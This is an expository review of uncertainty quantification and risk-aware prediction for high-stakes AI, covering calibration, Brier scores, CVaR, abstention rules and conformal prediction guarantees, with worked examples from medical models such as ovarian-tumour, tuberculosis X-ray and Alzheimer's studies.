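# Uncertainty quantification and risk-aware prediction in high-stakes AI: research challenges and opportunities

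## Uncertainty, risk and rare large losses

Uncertainty quantification is the part of statistics and machine learning that estimates how likely a prediction is to be wrong, or the range in which the truth may lie. Risk-aware prediction combines that estimate with how serious a mistake would be to decide whether to answer, answer more cautiously, or hand the case to a person. Both matter most where a machine-learning model (a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules) informs decisions about medical treatment, credit or prison sentences. Some mistakes in these settings are far more serious than others, and the most serious may be so rare that neither the developer nor the user has ever seen one.

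### Stated probabilities and how to check them

A diagnostic model can return either a label, "diseased" or "healthy", or a probability, such as a 30% chance of disease. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a system that reads retinal scans. A doctor would probably choose different tests and treatment for a patient with a 0.1% chance of disease than for one with a 30% chance, but a yes-or-no classifier would call both healthy.

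This only works if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of the scans to which it assigns an 80% chance of disease, 80% should show disease. To check calibration, one sorts cases with known outcomes into bands by stated probability and counts how many in each band show disease. The table shows the results for two imaginary models, each with 1,000 scans.

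| Stated chance of disease | Scans in the band | Diseased (calibrated model) | Diseased (overconfident model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 50 (10%) | 100 (20%) |
| 50% | 300 | 150 (50%) | 150 (50%) |
| 90% | 200 | 180 (90%) | 140 (70%) |

The overconfident model's low predicted probabilities are too low and its high ones too high. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps between predicted and observed rates, weighting each by the number of cases in its band. Here the gaps are 10, 0 and 20 percentage points, and their weighted average is 0.09, compared with 0 for the calibrated model. The result depends on how the bands are drawn and does not show whether the predictions are too high or too low, so statisticians prefer to look at the whole plot.

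Calibration alone is a weak requirement. In the calibrated column, 380 of the 1,000 scans show disease, so a model that gave every patient a 38% chance would also be calibrated, even though it couldn't distinguish diseased patients from healthy ones. Such a model lacks ranking ability, which is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a diagnosis, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient received a higher probability than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a system that reports confidence in its own answers, it is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than random, and 1 is perfect.

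A model can rank patients well and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, its AUROC was 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than the sum of its predicted probabilities. The paper also describes a thought experiment in which every ADNEX probability is divided by 100. The ranking of patients would not change, so the AUROC would stay at 0.91. But no woman would have a stated risk above 1%, so a surgeon who reserves advanced surgery for risks of 10% or more, a threshold doctors often use with this model, would offer it to none of the 434 women with cancer.

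A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated, even if nobody has tampered with it. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026) audited models that match chest X-rays to written descriptions of tuberculosis. On 662 images from Shenzhen, CheXficient ranked patients better than MedSigLIP, with an AUROC of 0.950 against 0.907, but had a larger calibration error, 0.247 against 0.148. The scores measure how much better an image fits one text than another, and Akhtar and colleagues state that they are not calibrated probabilities of disease. But they run from 0 to 1, so users could easily mistake them for probabilities. Rudner and Toner caution more generally that training pushes a classifier towards accurate outputs, and calibration is at best a by-product. A classifier must also spread its scores over the labels it has, so a model that reads handwritten zip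 codes will assign some digit a score even when the image shows a squashed insect.

The Brier score, which the American weather forecaster Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, folds ranking and calibration into one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

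A forecast of 80% adds 0.04 to the sum if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so a lower score is better. Because the errors are squared, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. On the Shenzhen images, MedSigLIP scores better, at 0.157 against 0.197, despite its weaker ranking.

Brier scores can be misleading when events are rare. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a model that gives everyone a 1% chance scores about 0.01, which is close to a perfect score of zero, even though the model has no skill at telling who is ill. Similarly, a low Brier score on rare disasters is little evidence that the model would have predicted one.

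### Chance and ignorance

A stated probability of 50% can reflect different kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is what an analyst attributes to chance in the outcome itself, and more data of the same kind will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is what an analyst attributes to information the model lacks, and more or better data would reduce it.

One medical model shows both kinds of uncertainty. *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data* uses blood tests to estimate the probability that a person is sensitised to allergens. The probability was 0.443 for people with middling levels of IgE, an antibody involved in allergy, and normal counts of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. The study attributes this uncertainty to biology, because some people with exactly these results are sensitised and some are not. For people with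 low IgE and very high eosinophil counts, the estimate itself was uncertain because there were only 36 of them.

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric (due to chance) or epistemic (due to missing knowledge) may not matter if a system must answer at once, as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) notes. It does matter when there are other options. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that a doctor facing real biological variation should manage the risk and accept it, whereas a gap in the model's knowledge calls for more data, a consultation, or no automated decision. It adds that most clinical systems merge the two into a single confidence score. The boundary also depends on how the problem is described. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as chance until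 somebody measures the coin's exact motion. Researchers dispute whether any method can separate the two kinds cleanly.

### From uncertainty to loss

None of these measures captures how much harm a mistake would do. *Belief at Risk* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty from risk on this basis. A very uncertain system can be low risk if its errors would do little harm, while a confident system can be high risk if it is wrong and the consequences are serious. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point about surgery, where good ranking and good calibration do not show that a model should guide the surgeon, because someone must also decide how harmful each kind of error is.

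A loss is a number that measures how bad an outcome is. The average loss is the sum of the losses divided by the number of cases. Machine-learning researchers usually call this average, or its expected value on new cases, the "risk". This confuses newcomers, because in ordinary speech a risk is a possible bad outcome, which an average can hide.

Two further measures, both familiar from finance, describe the largest losses in a distribution. Value-at-risk (VaR) at the worst 1% is the loss that only 1% of cases exceed. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at the worst 1% is the average loss over that worst 1%. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions that also cover awkward cases. If τ is the chosen fraction, VaR is the smallest value for which at least a fraction 1 − τ of the losses are at or below it. The estimate of CVaR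 from *N* cases is the average of the τ*N* largest losses, with τ*N* rounded up if necessary.

Suppose two models each handle 1,000 cases. Model A loses 1 unit in each of 100 cases. Model B loses 90 units in one case and nothing in the rest. For each model, the worst 1% is the ten cases with the largest losses.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 100/1,000 = 0.10 | 90/1,000 = 0.09 |
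| VaR, worst 1% | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 10/10 = 1 | 90/10 = 9 |

B is slightly better than A on average loss. Its VaR at the 99% level is zero, because 999 of its 1,000 losses are zero. VaR marks where the tail begins but doesn't measure how large the losses beyond that point are. CVaR averages the losses in the tail, so it is the only one of the three measures that reveals B's risk. A's ten worst losses are all 1, which gives a CVaR of 1, while B's are one loss of 90 and nine of 0, which gives a CVaR of 9.

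However, CVaR depends on the fraction of worst cases chosen. At the worst 10%, A's CVaR is still 1 and B's is 90/100, or 0.9, so B comes out ahead again. At the worst 0.1%, the figures are 1 and 90. A disaster much rarer than the chosen fraction is diluted by the uneventful cases averaged with it. A worse problem is that all the table's information about B depends on a single case. Without that case, B's average, VaR and CVaR would all be 0.

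Training a model to keep CVaR low is possible because of an equivalent formula, which Löhr and colleagues take from work by Rockafellar and co-authors in 2000:

CVaR = the minimum over *v* of [ *v* + (1/τ) × average of max(*L* − *v*, 0) ]

Here *L* is the loss in a case and *v* is a threshold. For model B the best threshold is 0, and the formula gives 0 + 0.09/0.01 = 9, as before. Once the threshold is fixed, the rest is an ordinary average over cases, which standard methods can minimise.

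This protection makes predictions less well calibrated. Löhr and colleagues give an example in which the true chances of two outcomes are 80% and 20%, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs, and only losses above 0.5 count. The prediction that minimises the excess is roughly 61% and 39%. It shifts probability to the unlikely outcome to reduce the loss if that outcome occurs. This may be a sensible basis for action, but a doctor who reads the 39% as a frequency will be misled. A system tuned for its worst cases should probably keep a separate set of calibrated probabilities for people to read.

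### When to pass a case on

The simplest way for a system to act on uncertainty is to abstain, either by declining to answer or by passing the case to a person. It should answer only if the expected loss from an error is smaller than the loss from passing the case on. Suppose a wrong answer causes a loss of 100 units and a specialist's review causes a loss of 5. The break-even point is then a 5% chance of error. At a 3% chance, the expected loss from answering is 3 units, so the system should answer. At 10%, the expected loss is 10 units, so it should pass the case to the specialist.

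*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) adds the expected cost of the specialist's errors to the cost of a review, because specialists also make mistakes. If the specialist gets 2% of cases wrong and each error costs 100 units, the cost of a review rises from 5 units to 7, and the system should answer when its chance of error is at most 7%.

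They also assign different losses to the two kinds of mistake, which makes the region of abstention lopsided. Suppose a missed disease has a loss of 100 units, a false alarm 10 and a perfect review 3, and let *p* be the probability of disease. The expected loss is 100*p* for dismissing the patient and 10(1 − *p*) for treating them. Dismissal therefore has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below 3%, treatment when it is above 70%, and review by a specialist in between.

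For language models, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) turns the rule into a marking scheme. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence required to answer. At *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% confident should abstain, because its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point. A model that is 95% confident should answer, because its expected score is half a point. The 10% threshold for ovarian surgery reflects the same nine-to-one ratio, since it accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer that receives one. Nine of the ten popular language model tests that the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such marking a guess never scores worse than "I don't know", so tuning a model to these tests encourages it to guess when it is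 unsure.

These calculations all assume that the stated probabilities are accurate. The overconfident model in the first table is right only 70% of the time when it states 90% confidence. If an error carries a loss of 100 units and a review a loss of 15, the expected loss from answering is 10 based on the model's stated confidence, so it answers. The actual expected loss is 30, twice the loss from a review.

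The rule also minimises average loss, so it can miss a rare, large loss like model B's unless the signal that triggers abstention helps to identify the dangerous case. Suppose a review counts as a loss of 1 unit. If nothing distinguishes B's one terrible case from the other 999, each case has an expected loss of 0.09, so none is reviewed and the loss of 90 occurs. If a measure of uncertainty narrows the danger down to ten cases, each has an expected loss of 9. Reviewing all ten then adds a loss of 10 units and prevents the loss of 90, provided the reviewer catches the terrible case.

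### Where the agenda came from

The Bernoullis and Gabriel Cramer discussed mathematical expectation in letters in the early eighteenth century, along with a puzzle that shows its limits. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives 2 ducats if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The expected payout is infinite because of enormous prizes that almost never come up, yet it seems foolish to pay much to play. *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk* (Holland and Tanabe, 2021) traces the use of the average from there to statistics, where Abraham Wald recast inference in 1939 as a decision with weighted errors, and then to Vladimir Vapnik's general formulation of machine learning and the standard textbooks, by which time few people remarked that using the average was a choice.

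Chow derived the optimal rule for rejecting a case, or abstaining from a prediction, in papers published in 1957 and 1970, according to *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026). *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the work that followed and separates ambiguity rejection, for cases that sit between two known classes, from novelty rejection, for cases that resemble nothing in the training data. The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" came separately, from mechanical modelling, according to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces their entry into machine learning to papers published between 2014 and 2017.

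Safety engineering gives a reason to consider uncertainty, risk and rare large losses together. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) uses a definition that engineers apply to bridges and chemical plants alike, in which safety is the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events. Risk here is the expected cost when the probabilities are known, and an event is harmful only if its cost passes some threshold. The standard method of minimising average loss on a set of examples covers the known probabilities, but it leaves out epistemic uncertainty and does not separate harmful events from minor errors.

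The examples may come from a different population than the cases the system is used on, which researchers call distribution shift. The X-ray audit shows this clearly. MedSigLIP detected tuberculosis with an AUROC of 0.953 when the comparison group was healthy people. When Akhtar and colleagues kept the same tuberculosis images but used people with other illnesses as the comparison group, the AUROC fell to 0.647. Even a sample from the right population contains few or no unusual cases, so the model's output on those cases reflects its built-in assumptions more than evidence.

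Varshney also points out that nobody experiences the average loss. Model B loses an average of 0.09 units per patient, but a clinic that uses it on 50 patients will most likely lose nothing and has a one in twenty chance of losing 90 units. Finally, the loss in a training formula is typically an abstract distance between prediction and truth, with no connection to injury or death.

A web portal that picks news stories can tolerate these problems because it makes billions of low-stakes predictions and can test freely. In Varshney's view, systems for diagnosis, lending and sentencing cannot, and they need the safety methods used in other kinds of engineering: designs that exclude a hazard altogether, safety margins, procedural safeguards such as audits, and mechanisms that fail safely, such as fuses. A classifier can fail safely by abstaining when its confidence is low. But many classifiers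 measure confidence by a case's distance from the boundary between classes, which means little in regions without training data. A case with a rare combination of features should therefore go to a person, however high the confidence score.

Varshney argues from definitions and examples and reports no experiment measuring how much harm the omissions cause. Some decision theorists hold that all uncertainty can be expressed as probabilities, which would merge the two parts of the definition. Varshney mentions this old objection only briefly and keeps the distinction. The practical complaint holds either way, because an assumed probability will not protect a patient if it is wrong.

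Using CVaR or the abstention rule to decide what to do about a rare loss requires knowing its probability and size, which neither method supplies. If model B fails once in a thousand cases on average, a test on 1,000 fresh cases has a better than one-in-three chance of showing no failures, and the failures that worry people most are far rarer than that. Mathematical proofs can provide evidence about such rare losses, within their assumptions. For example, conformal prediction uses held-out cases to build sets of answers that contain the truth at a chosen rate. Researchers can also test models and agents under controlled conditions, extrapolate from the largest observed losses, study how people respond to a system's stated uncertainty, search the records of systems already in use, or ask experts to map how a hazard could lead to harm. These sources rest on different assumptions and can fail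 in different ways.

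## What can be proved from held-out data

Conformal prediction turns the output of almost any model into a set or range of answers that contains the truth at a rate the user chooses. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing it in the late 1990s. Split conformal prediction, the version most researchers now use, needs only a trained model and held-out cases, meaning cases with known answers that the developer kept out of the training data.

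### Building an answer set

*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to a model that sorts microscope images of colon tissue into nine types, two of them associated with cancer. For each image, the model divides a total probability of 1 among the nine types. Suppose the developer has 99 held-out images and accepts an error rate of 10%. The procedure then has three steps.

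1. Score each held-out image by how badly the model did on it. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true type, so a probability of 95% gives a score of 0.05 and a probability of 3% gives 0.97.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. In general the position is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where *n* is the number of held-out cases and α is the accepted error rate. Here it is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
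3. For a new image, work out the score that each of the nine types would have if it were the true one. The answer set consists of every type whose score is at or below the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.8, the set contains every type with a probability of at least 20%. A clear image may get a single type, while an ambiguous one may get both "normal colon mucosa" and "cancer-associated stroma".

The same steps work when a model predicts a number, such as how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The score can be the gap between prediction and outcome. If the 90th smallest of the 99 gaps is 6 mmHg and the model predicts a fall of 12 mmHg, the range is 6 to 18 mmHg.

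The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the past and future cases would not change their joint probability. The score of the new image's true type is unknown, but it is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 held-out scores, ignoring ties. The answer set contains the true type exactly when that score is among the 90 lowest, which has probability 90/100. Vovk (2012) calls this result "almost obvious" in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*.

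The argument holds however good or bad the model is. If the model's probabilities were pure noise, the sets would still contain the truth 90% of the time, but most of them would list nearly every tissue type. High coverage is therefore no evidence of a good model, and users also need to look at the size of the sets. The argument does require the cases to be exchangeable. Random draws from one unchanging population meet this condition, but next year's patients may not be exchangeable with last year's.

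### From missed answers to losses

An answer set either contains the truth or misses it, but real mistakes vary in severity. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to losses of any size up to a known maximum *B*. In one example, a model marks polyps, which are growths in the gut, on colonoscopy images. The model gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a polyp and marks every pixel whose probability is above some threshold. The loss is the fraction of the polyp left unmarked. A lower threshold is more cautious because the model marks more of the image and so misses less of the polyp.

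The developer picks the least cautious setting that satisfies

*n*/(*n* + 1) × average held-out loss + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

where α is now the target for the expected loss. The left-hand side is the average loss over *n* + 1 cases if the new case turns out as badly as possible.

The proof compares the developer with someone who knows all *n* + 1 losses and picks the least cautious setting at which those losses average α or less. That choice does not depend on which case is the new one. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so its expected loss at that setting is at most α. The developer does not know the new loss and uses *B* in its place, which gives a setting at least as cautious. More caution never increases the loss, so the bound still holds.

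Conformal prediction is the special case in which a miss has a loss of 1 and anything else has a loss of 0. With 99 held-out cases and a target of 10%, the rule requires (misses + 1)/100 ≤ 0.1. At most nine of the cases can be misses, so the cut-off is again the 90th smallest score.

On the polyp images, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a target of 10% and used 1,000 images to choose the threshold and 781 others to check it. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average fraction missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Under mild conditions, the expected loss stays close to the target because it is at least α − 2*B*/(*n* + 1), which is 9.8% here.

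If more caution can increase the loss, the guarantee can fail badly. Angelopoulos and colleagues show by example that the expected loss can then be arbitrarily close to *B*, whatever the target. One remedy is to replace the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this can make the system far too cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) obtains weaker guarantees for some losses that can increase with caution. For example, it can correct a model's predictions so that they are right on average within each of several groups, up to an error that is smaller with more held-out cases and larger for rarer groups. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) keeps the original assumptions and improves on existing ways of choosing the setting without losing the bound.

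### The price of rare risks

The term *B*/(*n* + 1) remains even if the system makes no mistakes on the held-out cases. Suppose the largest possible loss is 1 and the target is an expected loss of 1 in 10,000. The rule requires 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ 1/10,000, so the developer needs at least 9,999 held-out cases, all without loss. If one case has a loss of 1, the minimum rises to 19,999.

| Target for expected loss | Cases needed with no loss | Cases needed with one loss of 1 |
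|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 199 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 1,999 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 19,999 |

With fewer cases, the developer has to fall back on the most cautious setting, such as passing every case to a person.

If exchangeability is the only assumption, no formula can use *n* clean cases, meaning cases with no loss, to prove an expected loss below 1/(*n* + 1). Suppose *n* + 1 cases are shuffled, and exactly one has a loss of 1 while the rest are clean. The bad case comes last with probability 1/(*n* + 1), so any fixed rule that lets the system act after *n* clean cases has an expected loss of at least 1/(*n* + 1). The lowest expected loss a developer can prove from 5,000 clean cases is therefore about 1 in 5,000, however safe the system is.

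The extra term also changes the comparison between the two imaginary models from the opening section. Over 1,000 cases, model A lost 1 unit in each of 100 cases, and model B lost 90 units in a single case, so B had the slightly lower average. If 1 and 90 are also the largest possible losses for A and B, the rule gives (100 + 1)/1,001, or about 0.10, for A and (90 + 90)/1,001, or about 0.18, for B. Model B now looks worse because its next loss could be so large. But the rule only works if someone knows the largest possible loss, and many kinds of accident have no obvious maximum.

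### Guarantees on the worst cases

A model with a low expected loss can still have very large losses in a small fraction of cases, so researchers have sought similar guarantees on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of cases. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that bounds the whole distribution of losses at once. The method assumes that the held-out losses are independent draws from the distribution that future losses will follow.

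The method starts by sorting the *n* held-out losses. The fraction of all future cases with a loss no larger than the *i*-th smallest held-out loss is unknown, but for continuous losses its probability distribution depends only on *i* and *n*. For the largest of 99 losses, the fraction averages 99%. Snell and colleagues use these distributions to compute a lower bound for each fraction, so that all the bounds hold at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They assign the largest possible loss to any part of the distribution that the bounds don't cover. This produces a pessimistic loss distribution. With the chosen probability, its average, value-at-risk and CVaR are all upper bounds on the true ones, so an auditor can choose the measure after seeing the data.

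Snell and colleagues tested this on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which a model has to list the objects. The loss combined objects missed with objects wrongly listed, and CVaR was the average loss on the worst tenth of photographs. Their best method guaranteed a CVaR of at most 0.419, about twice the actual 0.207. Two cruder bounds gave 0.97 and 1.0, which are useless because the loss cannot exceed 1 anyway. With the same number of held-out cases, the bound on the average loss was much tighter: the best technique they tried guaranteed 0.055 against an actual 0.048.

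The guarantees also depended on which measure the developer optimised. When Snell and colleagues chose the model's threshold to minimise the bound on the average, the guarantees were 0.088 for the average and 0.472 for CVaR. When they chose it to minimise the bound on CVaR, the guarantees were 0.107 and 0.453.

Yeh, Christianson and colleagues showed in *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) that conformal risk control can handle CVaR directly, a question Angelopoulos and colleagues had left open. They use the formula by Rockafellar and co-authors in which CVaR is the smallest value, over all thresholds *v*, of an ordinary average, so the average at any *v* fixed in advance is an upper bound on CVaR. They replace each loss *L* with *v* + max(*L* − *v*, 0)/τ, where τ is the worst fraction of interest, and apply the earlier rule to the new losses. This works because more caution still never increases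 the loss. The developer must choose *v* using separate data.

The method assumes that losses are exchangeable and have a known maximum, and that each loss moves in only one direction as the setting changes. If these assumptions hold, the CVaR of the next loss is at most the target, without the 5% chance of failure that Snell and colleagues allow. But the replacement also raises the maximum loss, from 1 to 100 when *B* = 1, *v* = 0 and the CVaR covers the worst 1%. Proving a CVaR of at most 0.1 then takes 999 held-out cases even if none shows a loss, whereas nine such cases would be enough to prove the same bound on the average loss.

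Yeh and colleagues also address how adding a guarantee after training can worsen the rest of a system's performance. On polyp images, holding the missed fraction to 1% could lead a standard model to mark up to 80% of the healthy pixels. They therefore bring the guarantee into training. They split each training batch in half, using one half to set the threshold by the conformal rule and the other to measure performance at that threshold, so training favours models that perform well under the constraint. Fresh held-out cases set the final threshold, so the proof still holds. Training this way reduced false positives by 23–42% on average across the three targets while still controlling the missed fraction.

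Their test of CVaR used a battery that buys and sells electricity based on a model's price forecasts and can scale its trades down towards zero to limit losses. Measured CVaR stayed within the target at every level tested, and training with the constraint improved a combined measure of profit, battery wear and flexibility by 7.2–22.6% over adding the constraint afterwards. With the CVaR target at 10, protecting against rarer losses reduced the average gain on that measure from 35.6, when the constraint covered the worst 10% of cases, to 9.0, when it covered the worst 1%. In the 1% case the measured CVaR was only 6.6, so the system took much less risk than the target allowed.

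The theorem requires a ceiling that no loss can exceed, but in this experiment Yeh and colleagues set the ceiling, 100 units at full trading, from the largest losses in their training and validation data. A price spike bigger than any in those data would break the assumption, and such spikes are a main reason to care about the tail.

### What the average leaves out

A 90% coverage guarantee applies to the average over everyone the system might be used on. If coverage is 94% for nine-tenths of patients and 54% for the rest, the average is 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54% = 90%, and the guarantee holds. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that a doctor's statements could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25.

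If 1% of patients have a disease, a system that returns the set "healthy" for everyone has 99% coverage but misses every sick patient. According to *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, when one class heavily outnumbers the other, the common class largely determines the cut-off, and coverage of the rare class can drop to nearly zero while overall coverage stays on target.

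Coverage may be too low for the patients who most need a reliable prediction. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined forecasts of biological markers and test scores in two long-running studies of Alzheimer's disease. Standard conformal methods met their coverage target overall but fell below it for the highest-risk subgroup in 57 of 68 checks. With one cut-off for the whole population, coverage was on average 6.1 percentage points too low for groups at high clinical risk, such as people with severe symptoms or a high-risk gene variant. The average shortfall was zero for groups defined by sex, age, education or race, although coverage for people aged 80 and over was about 5 points too low.

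The guarantee also averages over the held-out samples that the developer might have drawn, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit for conformal risk control. A hospital usually draws one sample and then uses the resulting cut-off for years. When Kladny and colleagues tested samples of only 10 held-out colon images, 19% of the samples produced coverage below 85%, against a target of 90%. The problem disappeared with samples of 200 images. The 19% is close to what theory predicts. With 10 images, the cut-off is the largest of the ten scores, so coverage falls below 85% if all ten come from the lowest 85% of the population's scores, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

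Vovk proved a guarantee for a single fixed sample, assuming independent draws from one distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is no more than

α + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

For 1,000 held-out cases, a nominal error rate of 10% and δ = 5%, the bound is 13.9%. A more exact version of the result lowers it to just under 12%. Kladny and colleagues argue that this kind of guarantee is the more relevant one for a clinic, though it is weak when the sample is small.

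### Why coverage for each individual is impossible

A patient would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like themselves. Lei and Wasserman (2012) proved in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* that no useful method can give one without assumptions about the data. If a method guaranteed at least 90% coverage at almost every combination of patient characteristics, for every possible distribution of the data, its ranges would have to be infinitely long wherever the exact combination has zero probability of recurring. Combinations of continuous measurements have zero probability of recurring exactly.

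The reason is that the data contain no other patient exactly like the new one. Suppose a blood measurement is so precise that no two people share a value, and the new patient's is 5.2713. Suppose also that a second world is identical except that people in a tiny interval around 5.2713 have completely different outcomes. If the interval is narrow enough, the held-out sample will almost certainly contain nobody from it. The data are then the same in both worlds, so the method returns the same range. To be right 90% of the time in both, that range must allow for any outcome the second world might contain, however extreme.

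Vovk proved a matching result for labels, showing that under the same guarantee, every possible label must appear in the patient's set with at least 90% probability. The set would therefore contain at least 90% of all labels on average, which makes it useless for diagnosis. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for the average and the median outcome among people with given characteristics.

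The theorem does not apply to characteristics that take only a few values, such as sex or blood group, because the sample can contain many people with the same value. It also does not apply if we assume that people with similar measurements have similar outcomes. Under such an assumption, a method by Lei and Wasserman approaches individual coverage as the sample grows. But the assumption is hardest to check for patients unlike anyone in the sample, for whom the guarantee would matter most.

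Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could meet a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage for every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population, however the subgroup is defined. One crude way is to require 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the errors then fall on one-tenth of the population, the error rate in that tenth is at most 5%. But ranges with 99.5% coverage are generally much wider than ranges with 95% coverage. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do meaningfully better without further assumptions. The difficulty comes from protecting every conceivable subgroup, including ones that no doctor would think of.

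### Calibrating by group

Protecting a short list of subgroups chosen in advance is much easier. The developer sorts the held-out cases into groups and computes a separate cut-off for each. Vovk proved that each group then gets its own guarantee, because the original argument applies within the group. The groups can also be the true labels, which fixes the problem with rare diseases. The developer uses only diseased patients to calibrate when "diseased" belongs in the set, so these patients are covered at the chosen rate. Lei and Wasserman divide the range of a measurement into intervals and calibrate separately in each.

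*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes a more flexible condition from recent work. The condition multiplies the difference between actual and promised coverage by a function *h* of the patient's characteristics and requires the result to average zero. If *h* is 1 for patients under 25 and 0 for everyone else, this is ordinary coverage for that group. Other choices of *h* can give patients graded weights, which avoids a sharp line between groups.

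All these methods need at least nine held-out cases in each group for 90% coverage and 19 for 95%. With fewer, the strict method returns an infinite range. An infinite range is no use to a doctor, so Zhong and colleagues used the largest score in the group as the cut-off instead. Coverage is then *n*/(*n* + 1), so a group with four held-out patients gets 80%, whatever the target. In one of the two Alzheimer's studies, where the target was 90%, coverage for people with two copies of the high-risk gene variant APOE4 was 86.7% with a single cut-off for everyone and 55.6% with a separate cut-off for that group.

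Zhong and colleagues identify two causes of poor coverage. Some groups have too few held-out cases, and more data would help. Others have unusually large errors, so a population-wide cut-off is too low for them however much data there is. The researchers compute a cut-off for each group, pool scores from several splits of the data to make the groups larger, and use the population-wide cut-off as a minimum. For people with two copies of APOE4, this raised coverage to 91.1%, but made the ranges about 1.6 times as wide as those from a population-wide cut-off. Coverage within a group is also still an average, so it can be high even if coverage is poor for a smaller group within it that nobody checked.

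### When the population changes

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, so the proof no longer applies. *CLEAR* (2025) notes that the guarantee can fail even if only the mix of patients changes and the relationship between their characteristics and outcomes stays the same. In the example with 94% coverage for nine-tenths of patients and 54% for the rest, average coverage falls to 74% if the second group grows to half of all patients, even though nothing has changed within either group. Larger shifts can reduce coverage much more. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tests five models for chronic kidney disease against a 90% coverage target. Four met the target on patients from the original dataset, but all five fell below 30% on a second dataset.

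If the developer knows how the mix has changed, reweighting can restore the guarantee. Each held-out case gets a weight equal to such cases' share of the new population divided by their share of the old one. In the example, the second group went from 10% to 50% of patients, so its cases get a weight of 5, while the first went from 90% to 50%, so its cases get about 0.56. The cut-off is the score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total, counting the new case's own weight.

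This restores the average for the new mix, but it has three weaknesses. The developer must know the weights or estimate them, and errors in the estimates weaken the guarantee. A few heavily weighted cases can also dominate the result. With 100 held-out cases in the example, the ten from the second group carry half the total weight, so the sample is only about as informative as 36 equally weighted cases. Finally, reweighting cannot help with types of patients missing from the held-out data, or with a disease that has changed. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the approach from coverage to other losses.

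Online updating adjusts the prediction sets as outcomes arrive, without requiring knowledge of the shift. Gibbs and Candès introduced this idea for conformal prediction in 2021. For a 10% error rate, the system can widen the sets by nine small steps after each miss and narrow them by one step after each success. If the width stays within fixed limits, the widening and narrowing must roughly cancel over time, which requires about nine successes for every miss. This follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds even if an adversary chooses the cases.

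But it only controls the long-run error rate. A system that returned every possible answer nine times and no answer the tenth time would also be right 90% of the time. The method needs the true outcome reasonably soon, which is difficult if a diagnosis takes years to confirm. It corrects itself only after a mistake, which is too late if the mistake is fatal.

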